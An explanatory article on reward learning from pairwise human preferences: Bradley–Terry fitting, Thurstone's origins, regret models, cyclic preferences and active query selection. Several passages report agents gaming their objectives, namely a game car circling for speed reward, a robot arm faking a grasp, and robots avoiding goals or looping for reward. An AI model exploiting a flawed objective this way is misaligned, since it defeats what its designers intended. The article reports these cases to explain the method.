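# Learning an objective function from pairwise human preferences, in robotics and beyond

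## What the method is and where it came from

Learning an objective function from pairwise preferences is a way to give a machine a goal without writing a formula for it. People compare two of the machine's outputs at a time and say which is better. A program infers a scoring rule that would explain their choices, and the machine then searches for outputs that score well. The method is useful for goals like a good backflip, which most people can recognize but very few could define with a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

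The same is true of a comfortable car ride or a helpful answer to a question. The modern form of the method developed largely in robotics, but it doesn't depend on robots, and people now apply it to text, images, molecules and medical devices.

### Objectives, policies and trajectories

The scoring rule, or objective function, gives each output or behaviour a number, and a higher number is better. Roboticists usually call it a reward function.

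The second name comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to the next situation. Over many rounds, training shifts the program towards actions that lead to a larger total reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Running the policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of situations and actions. A short piece of a trajectory is called a segment or clip.

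In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function at the start. This is easy for chess, where a win is worth one point and a loss nothing. It is harder for a robot learning to scramble an egg, an example Christiano and colleagues use, because the reward has to be computed from the robot's sensor readings and no sensor measures whether the egg came out well.

The true objective is what people actually want from the egg, and the system never observes it. The system has only the answers of raters, the people who compare two options and say which is better. Each question put to a rater is called a query. From the answers, the system fits a learned objective, which is an estimate of the true one. When that estimate is a neural network used to train another system, it is called a reward model. This method assumes that a person's wants can fit on a single numerical scale,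 which is a strong assumption and sometimes false.

### The loop

The work goes round in four steps.

1. Show a pair. The system produces two outputs and presents them to a rater. At the beginning these are close to random: the backflip robot started out by flailing.
2. Record the choice. The record holds the two outputs and the rater's pick. The rater gives no score and no reasons, though some systems also accept "equally good" or "cannot compare".
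3. Refit the objective. The program adjusts the learned objective so that the options people picked tend to score above the ones they passed over. Most systems rely here on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores.
4. Search for better outputs. The system looks for outputs that score highly on the learned objective as it now stands. With a robot, this usually means reinforcement learning, with the learned objective supplying the reward. The new outputs then furnish the next pairs.

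The method learns an objective, rather than having the rater give every reward, mostly because people are slow. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience while the rater spent less than one hour answering queries. The learned objective scored the behaviour that nobody watched. Relying on it saves the rater time but is also the method's main risk, because the system acts on a generalisation from a few hundred judgments.

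Repeating the queries as the robot learns also matters. A rater who sees only flailing can prefer the flailing that tips backwards, but those choices carry almost no information about a good landing. The rater can compare landings only once the robot can get off the ground.

### What the alternatives demand of people

A designer who writes the objective by hand has to anticipate the ways in which a high score could go with a bad result, and designers regularly miss some. Stanford University's *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want* (2019) describes a car in a computer game that was rewarded for speed and drove in a tight circle. I-Connect007's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* describes how Erdem Biyik, then a Stanford graduate student, tried to get a robot arm to grasp a cylinder and hold it up. He specified a closed hand, an object above a certain height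 and a hand at the same height. The arm met all three conditions by rolling the cylinder to the edge of the table, knocking it upward and making a fist next to it in the air.

OpenAI's researchers also wrote a reward for the backflip by hand, so the two approaches can be compared directly. Their formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by one plus 0.3 times the robot's height, with smaller bonuses for the power in its joints and for sliding backwards. It contains no term for the landing. The formula took two hours to write and produced backflips, but the researchers judged them a lot less elegant than the ones trained from comparisons. The example illustrates the point but is weak evidence for it, because it covers a single behaviour and the judges had devised the method themselves.

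Numerical ratings require less of the person, who only has to score what the machine has done. But the scores have to mean the same thing each time and for every rater. The *Conclusion* to Stanford University's textbook on learning from human preferences lists this calibration problem as the drawback of ratings. Ratings do show how much better one option is than another, which a single comparison does not. Sometimes the numbers are arbitrary. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, cites a medical study that assigned a reward of −60 to the death of the patient. A reward of −600 might well have produced a policy that treated patients more cautiously, and there is no medical basis for choosing between the two figures.

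Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They observed this while running the project and did not measure it. They also tested how well an objective could be fitted to each kind of answer, using simulated answers instead of human ones. On simulated robots, an objective fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better. So part of the advantage of comparisons, where there is one, comes from the statistics rather than the rater.

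In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs a task and the program infers a reward function that would make the performance a good one. This works only if somebody has the skill to perform the task. In swarm robotics, for example, many small robots act together, and an expert can hardly design the reward or demonstrate the behaviour, but can often still rank what the robots do (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012, *APRIL*).

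Even skilled demonstrations can misrepresent what people want. People want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they themselves drive, for example, so a car that copied its owner would displease them. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that systems trained on demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that demonstrations do not determine a unique reward function. In the extreme case, any demonstration is optimal under a reward function that gives every behaviour the same value. A series of consistent comparisons rules that function out, because it predicts that both options are equally likely to be chosen in every query.

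Comparisons require the least from the person, who only has to tell better from worse, but each answer carries at most one bit of information. The 900 choices used to train the backflip therefore carry at most about 112 bytes. The rater also has to see a difference that matters, which isn't always possible. Participants in the Stanford work complained of queries whose two options looked the same or seemed irrelevant to the task.

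Demonstrations and comparisons can be combined to learn a reward function. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) started from demonstrations and refined the result with comparisons. This learned faster than comparisons alone, and about 80 percent of people preferred the robot's behaviour to behaviour learned from demonstrations alone. Developers of language models later settled on the same order, with written examples first and comparisons second. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides a theory for combining such sources, in which a demonstration, a comparison, or even a shove that pushes the robot away can count as evidence about one hidden reward function.

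### From handwriting to robots

The method's statistical core dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the quality of a handwriting specimen or a child's drawing. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he started from the observation that the same person, comparing the same two specimens on different days, can give different answers. He took this to mean that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value, and he used the size of the fluctuation as the unit of measurement.

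In the simplest version, the impression each specimen makes fluctuates by the same amount, independently of the others. The distance between two specimens is then S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x, where x is the point on a standard normal curve that matches the share of judgments favouring the first. If a judge prefers specimen A to B 84 times in 100, x is about 1 and A sits 1.41 units above B. If the judge also prefers B to C 84 times in 100, A must sit 2.83 units above C, and the judge should prefer A to C about 98 times in 100. If the observed share is far from that, the scale is wrong. Thurstone had this kind of test in mind in *The Measurement of Value* when he called the unit "frankly subjective" but insisted that the method allows formal checks of consistency.

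Thurstone's law of comparative judgment originally applied to one person judging repeatedly. Thurstone thought it could be extended to a group of judges as long as prejudices about particular features of the items being compared did not divide the group. Developers of modern systems with thousands of raters often don't check whether this condition holds.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players from tournament results at about the same time. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* recounts that the field was then mostly inactive for some 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley had come to the subject through sensory testing, where the taster is often the only measuring instrument. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, derived the same form of rule from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over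 another should not depend on the other options available.

The economist Daniel McFadden drew on Thurstone and Luce to build models that infer what travellers value from the trips they make. He tested them by forecasting ridership on San Francisco's BART railway before it opened. According to McFadden's account in ACCESS Magazine, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. His team predicted 6.3 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden conceded that they had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. An objective fitted to choices can therefore predict well and still be wrong about what people care about.

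In all of this work, someone else supplied the options being compared. Thurstone, for example, did not write new specimens to score higher on the scale. Machine learning added the fourth step of the loop, the search for options that score higher. Errors in the scale that were tolerable for measurement then became a concern.

Two groups took that step independently in 2011. Before then, people who taught such systems had mostly given rewards or advice directly, as in TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag designed the method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* with swarm robots in mind. The robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, the program fits an objective to the rankings, and the robot uses that objective to train itself before the next demonstration. In one test, a simulated robot with eight short-range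 infrared sensors reached the goal in a maze after an average of 39 demonstrations to the expert, against 140 when the search used the expert's preferences directly, with no learned objective to filter out unpromising policies. The expert, however, was a rule in the simulator that favoured whichever policy got closer to the goal or arrived sooner. The experiment therefore shows that the learned objective reduces the number of queries, but not how well the method copes with people, who get tired and change their minds.

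Cheng and colleagues compared single actions in a given situation instead of whole policies. Their program learned from these comparisons to rank the actions available in each situation, and it needed no numerical objective. It could also learn from a comparison between two mediocre actions, whereas an earlier method learned from a situation only when one action clearly beat all the others.

Two groups applied the idea to harder problems in 2017. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, worked on robots and simulated driving, where the options are continuous movements among other moving agents. Their system generated queries so that each answer would eliminate as many candidate objectives as possible, and they tested it with real people as well as in simulation. Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks for both the policy and the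 learned objective, and showed people short clips instead of the whole trajectories used in earlier work. Developers now train chatbots with a direct descendant of this scaled-up version.

### Two names for overlapping things

The name "preference-based reinforcement learning" came from the 2011 papers, and *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gave the method a formal framework. About a decade later, people working on language models introduced the term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF), which at first meant the same thing. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, widely cited as a founding work of RLHF, used the older vocabulary.

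Usage has since changed, and researchers disagree about what the terms cover. Jeon and colleagues reserve the older term, preference-based reinforcement learning, for methods that learn a policy directly from preferences without fitting an objective, while other researchers also include methods that fit one. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader category. They limit preference-based reinforcement learning to relative judgments, such as comparisons and rankings, while RLHF also includes numerical scores, corrections, advice about actions and comments in ordinary language. Learning an objective from pairwise preferences falls under both terms when reinforcement learning is used to optimize that objective. Neither term fits when no reinforcement learning is involved, as may be the case when a chemist uses comparisons to choose the next molecule to make.

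## Turning choices into an objective function

To turn a list of choices into an objective function, a program searches for the scores that best explain the choices. Most systems do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the scores of two options into the chance that a rater will pick each one.

### The formula and its loss

If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of options A and B, the model is

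P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

A score gap of zero gives a 50 percent chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A, so if raters choose A four times for every time they choose B, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

To fit the scores, the program minimises a loss:

loss = −Σ ln P(chosen option over rejected option)

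Each recorded choice adds a penalty, which is small if the scores made that choice likely. The penalty is 0.11 if the model gave the chosen option a 90 percent chance, 0.69 for 50 percent and 2.30 for 10 percent. With a short list of options, the program can adjust each score directly. A robot or a chatbot can produce countless outputs, so the program instead adjusts the parameters of a function that computes the scores.

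The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and no number of choices can reveal where zero lies. This is usually harmless because the highest-scoring option stays the same, but it can do a lot of harm when a robot collects reward at every step and its actions determine when the task ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a robot that receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so that the shortest route is best. If every fitted reward is 2 higher, two clips of equal length gain the same amount and the predicted choices don't change. But the robot now earns +1 per step, so its best policy is never to reach the goal. Fixing the length of every task in advance avoids this problem.

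The scale of the scores is also arbitrary and depends on how noisy the choices are. Suppose two raters want the same thing, but one is careful and picks A over B 98 times in 100, while the other is in a hurry and picks A 80 times in 100. The fitted gaps between the scores of A and B are 3.89 and 1.39. The choices determine only the product of the true gap and the rater's reliability, and most programs set the reliability to 1. If a rater never picks B, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the fitted gap grows without limit unless the program penalises large scores.

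Some noise in people's choices is useful, though. Knox and colleagues consider a robot that can take a safe reward of 0 or gamble, with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. A perfectly consistent rater who compares outcomes will always prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Yet the gamble is worth taking at 11 and not at 9. Occasional mistakes would help distinguish the two cases, because under the Bradley–Terry model people make more mistakes when two options are closer in value.

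### Three options that do not fit

Suppose raters prefer A to B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B to C in 7 of 10. The score gaps are ln 4 = 1.39 and ln(7/3) = 0.85. The gap between A and C is therefore 2.23, so the model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 90 percent of the time, even though no one has compared the two directly.

Now suppose raters do compare A with C, and prefer A in only 5 of 10 comparisons. That result implies a gap of zero between A and C, and no set of three scores can produce all three gaps. The program then fits scores of about 0.69 for A, 0.14 for B and 0 for C, which reproduce none of the observed shares.

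| Comparison | Observed | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 63% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% |
| A over C | 50% | 67% |

The refitted model does match the total wins exactly, with its probabilities adding up to 13 wins in 20 comparisons for A, 9 in 20 for B and 8 in 20 for C. With so few comparisons, the mismatch could also be due to chance. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, a mismatch at least this large would occur about 6 percent of the time, according to a standard test. With 100 comparisons per pair and the same percentages, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

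Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state that the model holds exactly when each option can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their numbers. In the example, odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3 would require odds of about 9.3 to 1 for A over C, but the observed odds are even. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, states the same condition as a test on loops. The logarithms of the odds must add up to zero around a loop such as A to B to C and back to A. In the example, they add up to 2.23.

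Pukdee and colleagues prove that the condition also holds whenever the winning and losing options for a given question are drawn independently, as when one program writes good answers and a separate program writes bad ones. The fitted score then measures how much more common an answer is among the winners than among the losers. The condition is doubtful when people make each winner by editing the loser, a natural way to produce training data.

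When the condition fails, the program still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that with enough data, these scores give the predicted probabilities closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). The divergence is averaged over pairs, weighted by how often raters compared each pair, so the scores depend on which pairs the system showed them. If raters had compared A with C 100 times instead of 10, and had again split evenly, the refitted model would score C above B. It would predict that raters prefer B to C only 46 percent of the time, even though they preferred B in 7 of 10 comparisons.

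More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model and choices that didn't, then fitted the model to as many as 131,072 of each. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the model, but was still 6.6 points when they didn't.

Xing shows that the Bradley–Terry model can rank options wrongly even when most raters prefer the better option in every pair. Suppose A is the best of three options and C the worst. Raters prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent of the time and B to C 88 percent of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, B wins more often in total than A, so the model gives B the higher score. Xing attributes such patterns to raters noticing some differences more easily than others. A near-even split can mean that two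 answers are about equally good, or that one contains a serious mistake that is hard to spot. The model treats both cases as a small gap in quality.

### How much data the fit needs

Even when the model is correct, some objectives are much easier to learn than others. Pukdee and colleagues trace the difference to two quantities, margin and connectivity.

The margin is the true difference in score between two options. The program still ranks the two correctly if the error in its estimate of that difference is smaller than the margin, so a rough estimate is enough when the margin is wide.

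Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the options. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two groups, the comparisons can't show where one group stands relative to the other, and connectivity is zero. For more complicated objectives, Pukdee and colleagues look for the two candidate objectives that are hardest to tell apart. They divide how much these two disagree on the pairs that raters compared by how much they disagree on the options that the objective will later have to score.

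The guarantee they prove has the following form, for any gap k:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a gap of at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the objective and shrinks with the number of choices. Halving the gap quadruples the subtracted term, while halving the connectivity doubles it. The bound covers the worst case, so high connectivity does not ensure good results. In the simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

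They also trained reward models on 10,000 choices from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on general-purpose questions from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82 percent of test pairs correctly. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity of the four datasets but the narrowest margins, reached 78 percent. The models trained on two safety datasets, which had wide margins and low connectivity, reached 74 and 75 percent. These results fit the theory, but there were only four datasets, and another reward model, not people, supplied the test answers. The ordering is also imperfect, since the safety dataset with the lower connectivity gave slightly better accuracy. Connectivity is more practical than margins for people collecting data, because they can compute it from the comparisons, whereas margins depend on the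 objective that the program has yet to learn.

### Three forms of objective

The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices but does not specify how the program computes a score. The three common forms of scoring function differ in what they can express and in how many choices are needed to fit them.

| Form | What it can express | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted features | For each feature, that more is better or that less is better | Well-chosen features and few choices |
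| Gaussian process | Smooth curves, including a preference for middling values | A small number of features and few choices |
| Neural network | Almost any pattern, including patterns in raw text or images | Hundreds to many thousands of choices |

In a weighted-feature objective for driving, a designer picks measurements such as speed and distance to the next car, and the program learns one weight for each. It learns quickly because it has few weights to estimate. But a weight on speed can only reward going faster or going slower. To reward driving at about 50 kilometres an hour, the designer has to add a feature that measures how far the car's speed is from 50, and so must already know roughly what people want.

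A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. It assumes that options with similar features have similar scores, so each answer raises or lowers the estimated scores of options near the ones compared. It also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, which helps in choosing the next query. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, fitted one using Thurstone's normal curve instead of the logistic function. Because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, they fixed the score of one reference point.

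The researchers compared the Gaussian process with weighted features on a robot arm playing a kind of mini-golf, where the robot controlled only the speed and angle of the shot. Ten people each privately scored eight targets, then answered 15 queries for each method, mixed with five random queries kept for testing. The Gaussian process predicted 74 percent of the test choices, against 62 percent for weighted features. On a nine-point scale, people rated its final shot 6.9, against 3.4 for weighted features. Weighted features were bound to do poorly on this task, because a weighted sum of speed and angle always peaks at the edge of the robot's range and several targets lay in the middle. A Gaussian process trained on random queries also predicted only 62 percent of choices, so its advantage in prediction depended on asking informative questions. In simulations where the true objective was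 a weighted sum, weighted features learned faster and the Gaussian process caught up later.

Gaussian processes need a lot of computation when there are many features, and somebody still has to choose the features. A neural network can learn its own features, but it has many more parameters to fit, and the simulated backflip alone took about 900 comparisons. A common compromise is to take the features that a large network has already learned from other data and fit only the weights applied to them. Pukdee and colleagues did this in their test of the four datasets, using the internal features of a language model.

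### What a rater compares

In robotics, the rater compares clips, but the objective assigns a reward to each step. Most systems connect the two by assuming that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues think this assumption is wrong. They describe two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's sum, while the crash comes too late to lower the first's. The summed-reward model therefore predicts that people will tend to prefer the first clip, but most people would surely choose the second.

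They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the largest total reward obtainable from a situation onwards. Take the robot that receives −1 for every step. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2. The regret of the first clip is 0, and that of the second is 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The probability of choosing a clip is then the logistic function of the difference in regret, with lower regret preferred.

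When actions have uncertain results, a slightly longer formula for regret measures the quality of a decision apart from luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices made according to regret is enough to determine which policies are best. The same number of choices made according to summed reward is not always enough, as the robot that avoids its goal and the gamble both show.

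An experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk tested whether regret or summed reward better describes people's choices. Workers learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. Excluding those who misunderstood the task left 1,812 choices from 50 participants. Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward did, but neither model predicted them well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 percent for the option a person chose.

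With small sets of choices, objectives fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the summed-reward model. With about 180 choices or more, both models led to near-optimal driving every time. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than driving at random without them.

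The regret model has its own drawbacks. It assumes that raters can recognise the best course of action, which is less likely when they are not experts, and the program has to re-estimate the best possible future each time the objective changes. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, in which raters consider what happens after a clip ends but need to understand only where the policy they are watching leads, not what the best policy would do.

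Systems built on summed reward work well, which is puzzling if people really choose by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. When people choose by regret, these systems end up learning each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for every other. Using the advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged and makes learning easier, because each immediate reward already shows which action is best. Estimation errors can be dangerous, however. If the best action in some situation scores slightly above zero, a robot may be able to collect that amount repeatedly by going round in a loop.

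People's choices also depend on how researchers word the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked some participants "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path do you prefer?" The first wording moved choices slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret in the same task. Showing participants the regret or summed reward of each clip had a much clearer effect, but that requires already knowing the true objective. Nine people per wording is too few to settle which question is best, but the results do show that changing the instructions, as well as the formula, can make a program's assumption about raters more accurate.

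These distinctions matter less for most language models, because raters usually compare complete single answers, and a single answer counts as one step.

### Preferences that run in circles

Both accounts still assign one number to each clip, so neither can represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, allow such cycles by giving each option at least two coordinates, x and y, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, they replace the score gap with

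x(A) · y(B) − y(A) · x(B)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as it should. If y is 1 for every option, the expression becomes x(A) − x(B), as in the Bradley–Terry model. But if the three options are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next about 70 percent of the time, so no option is best. More pairs of coordinates allow more complicated patterns. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formula to earlier extensions of utility theory that permitted cycles.

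Zhang and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on a test made of cycles, where a Bradley–Terry model could only guess. However, they constructed the cycles from existing ratings of several qualities, so the test shows that their model can represent cycles but doesn't measure how often people's choices form them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found that with a fixed number of coordinates, the model cannot represent an option that beats every member of some cycles. They therefore add an ordinary score gap to the cyclic term. With one small language model, this improved results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 1.23 percent.

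The gain is modest, perhaps because strong cycles are rare. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) pooled crowd workers' judgments and found that 96 percent of triples were consistent with a ranking when workers had to pick a winner. But when ties were allowed and item A tied with B and B tied with C, A did not necessarily tie with C.

However, the Bradley–Terry model requires more than a consistent ranking. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that preferences can contain a cyclic component and still form a ranking. This happens in Xing's example, where A wins both its comparisons but receives a lower score than B.

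Xing looked for such a component in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. In 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, it made up 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds, while chance alone would produce 2.5 percent on average. The excess was statistically significant but very small. After correcting for chance, using a single score per model lost about 0.0013 bits per vote. The estimated excess was largest for coding questions. Xing suggests that judging those answers may take more attention, but the study did not measure attention. Pooling votes from different people and different questions can also create cycles that are not in any individual voter's preferences.

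## Choosing what to ask, and how

The answer to a pairwise query carries at most one bit of information, and none if the query is badly chosen. A system can therefore learn an objective from fewer queries if it chooses them well, which researchers call active learning. This is easiest to follow when the objective is a weighted sum of features, where each answer cuts the set of possible weights in two.

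### Cutting up the possible weights

Suppose a car's objective is a weighted sum of two features, its speed and its gap to the car ahead, with weights w₁ and w₂ that can be negative. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which drive scores higher, so only their direction matters. On a compass, east would represent positive weight on speed alone, and north positive weight on the gap alone. At the start, the true objective could lie anywhere in the 360 degrees.

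A query shows two drives, A and B. If A is d₁ units faster than B and its gap is d₂ units larger, A scores higher when

w₁ · d₁ + w₂ · d₂ > 0

This condition draws a straight line through the centre of the compass, and the answer tells the system which side the weights are on.

1. A is one unit faster, but its gap is one unit smaller. The rater picks B, so w₂ is larger than w₁, and 180 degrees remain.
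2. A is one unit faster and its gap is one unit larger. The rater picks A, so w₁ + w₂ is positive, and 90 degrees remain.
3. The gaps are equal and A is faster. The rater picks A, so w₁ is positive, and 45 degrees remain.

The rater evidently values both features, and a unit of gap more than a unit of speed. A good fourth query would make A 2.4 units faster with a gap one unit smaller, because the answer would halve the remaining 45-degree range of directions. Making A one unit faster with a gap two units smaller would be a bad choice, because the rater would be expected to pick B under every remaining pair of weights. If raters never made mistakes, ten well-chosen queries would narrow the range to about a third of a degree.

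Because raters make mistakes, the system gives every possible set of weights a probability instead of deleting those on the wrong side of the line, so later answers can outweigh a mistaken one. After each answer, it multiplies each set's probability by the chance that a rater with those weights would give that answer, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

### Volume removal

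Sadigh and colleagues chose each query to remove as much probability as possible before the rescaling, a rule known as volume removal. If p is the chance that the rater will pick A, averaged over all the possible weights, the expected amount removed is

2p(1 − p)

This is largest, at 0.5, when p is one half, so the rule favours pairs whose answer the system can't predict. The system generated these pairs itself from movements the car could physically make. In simulated driving, it learned faster than versions that did not choose their queries or did not generate new ones.

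However, an answer can be unpredictable for two reasons. Some candidate objectives may strongly favor one answer while others strongly favor the other, or every candidate may make both answers equally likely. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that volume removal doesn't distinguish between these cases. A pair of identical clips gives p = 0.5 under every objective, so it gets the highest possible rating, even though the answer provides no information. They argue that volume removal works in practice because its search is imperfect and usually stops at another pair before finding two identical clips.

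Nearly identical pairs remain a problem. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car learning how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles an hour. The query that splits the range in half compares 24.9 with 25.1, speeds too close for anyone to feel the difference.

### Information gain

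Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the query with the largest expected information gain instead:

gain = H(average p) − average of H(p)

Here p is the chance of picking A under one candidate objective, and both averages run over all the candidates. H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An even chance has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90 percent chance has 0.47 and a certainty has 0. The first term in the gain is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the rater's objective were known, because the rater finds the choice hard. Subtracting it favours queries whose answers the system can't predict but the rater can give easily.

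In a simple example, two candidate objectives are equally likely. One predicts that the rater will pick A with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the first term, the entropy of the average prediction, is 1 bit. The second term, the average entropy of the two predictions, is 0.47 bits, so the answer provides 0.53 bits of information. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. The system starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which objective is right. If the rater picks A, the first candidate becomes 90 percent likely, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

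| Pair shown | Chance of A under each candidate | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates disagree | 90% and 10% | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| Identical clips | 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Candidates lean the same way | 90% and 60% | 0.38 | 0.09 bits |
| Candidates agree | 90% and 90% | 0.18 | 0 bits |

A real objective has infinitely many candidate weights, so the program draws a sample of them and averages over it. In their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random pairs in advance and computed the gain for each one before every query. This takes about as much computation as volume removal.

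Finding the best sequence of queries is intractable, so both rules optimize only the next query. The 2019 paper claimed to prove that this shortcut is close to optimal for information gain. The 2020 paper withdrew the guarantee because it requires a form of diminishing returns that accounts for the answers as they arrive, and information gain lacks that property. Volume removal has a guarantee, but only for the amount of probability removed, which indicates little about how well the system learns.

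Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop. The designer assigns each query a threshold, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and the system stops when no query's information gain exceeds its threshold. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this stopping rule is optimal in expectation. The designer still has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth, because the theory doesn't determine this.

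If people will also demonstrate the task, they should do so before the queries begin. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the system can choose better queries once it has seen one. In simulations with volume removal, Bıyık and colleagues found that one demonstration and ten queries taught the system as much as 20 to 35 queries alone, depending on the task. But on a simulated robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, three demonstrations worked less well than one.

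### How the questions felt to people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with real people on three tasks. Fifteen participants taught a simulated car to drive on a highway and a simulated robot to toss an object into a basket. Twelve taught a physical Fetch robot, a single-armed model, to reach for a target among obstacles. For each task, each participant answered 15 queries from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule produced each query.

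After every query, participants rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart. They rated the information-gain queries significantly easier than the volume-removal queries on all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that participants could not tell apart, and information gain produced significantly fewer on the driving and tossing tasks.

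At the end of those two tasks, participants watched two behaviours, each optimised for one of the learned objectives, and significantly preferred the one based on information gain. The researchers did not run this comparison on the physical robot because computing the best movement for its arm would have taken too long.

The groups were small, and participants ranked the features by importance before answering any queries. The researchers added this step to make the answers more consistent, but it may also have made people's choices fit the weighted-sum model the program used more closely. The study also had no random queries for comparison. In simulations, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random queries. Part of the difference people noticed may therefore come from how hard volume removal's queries are.

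Choosing a query also takes time. In a separate study with the Fetch robot, the system needed about 45 seconds to generate each volume-removal query, and several of the 15 participants complained about the wait.

### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

Information gain treats uncertainty about every part of the objective as equally important. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that this wastes queries, because some weights hardly affect what the robot will do. For example, a car that will only drive in a desert doesn't need to learn how much its owner dislikes skidding on ice.

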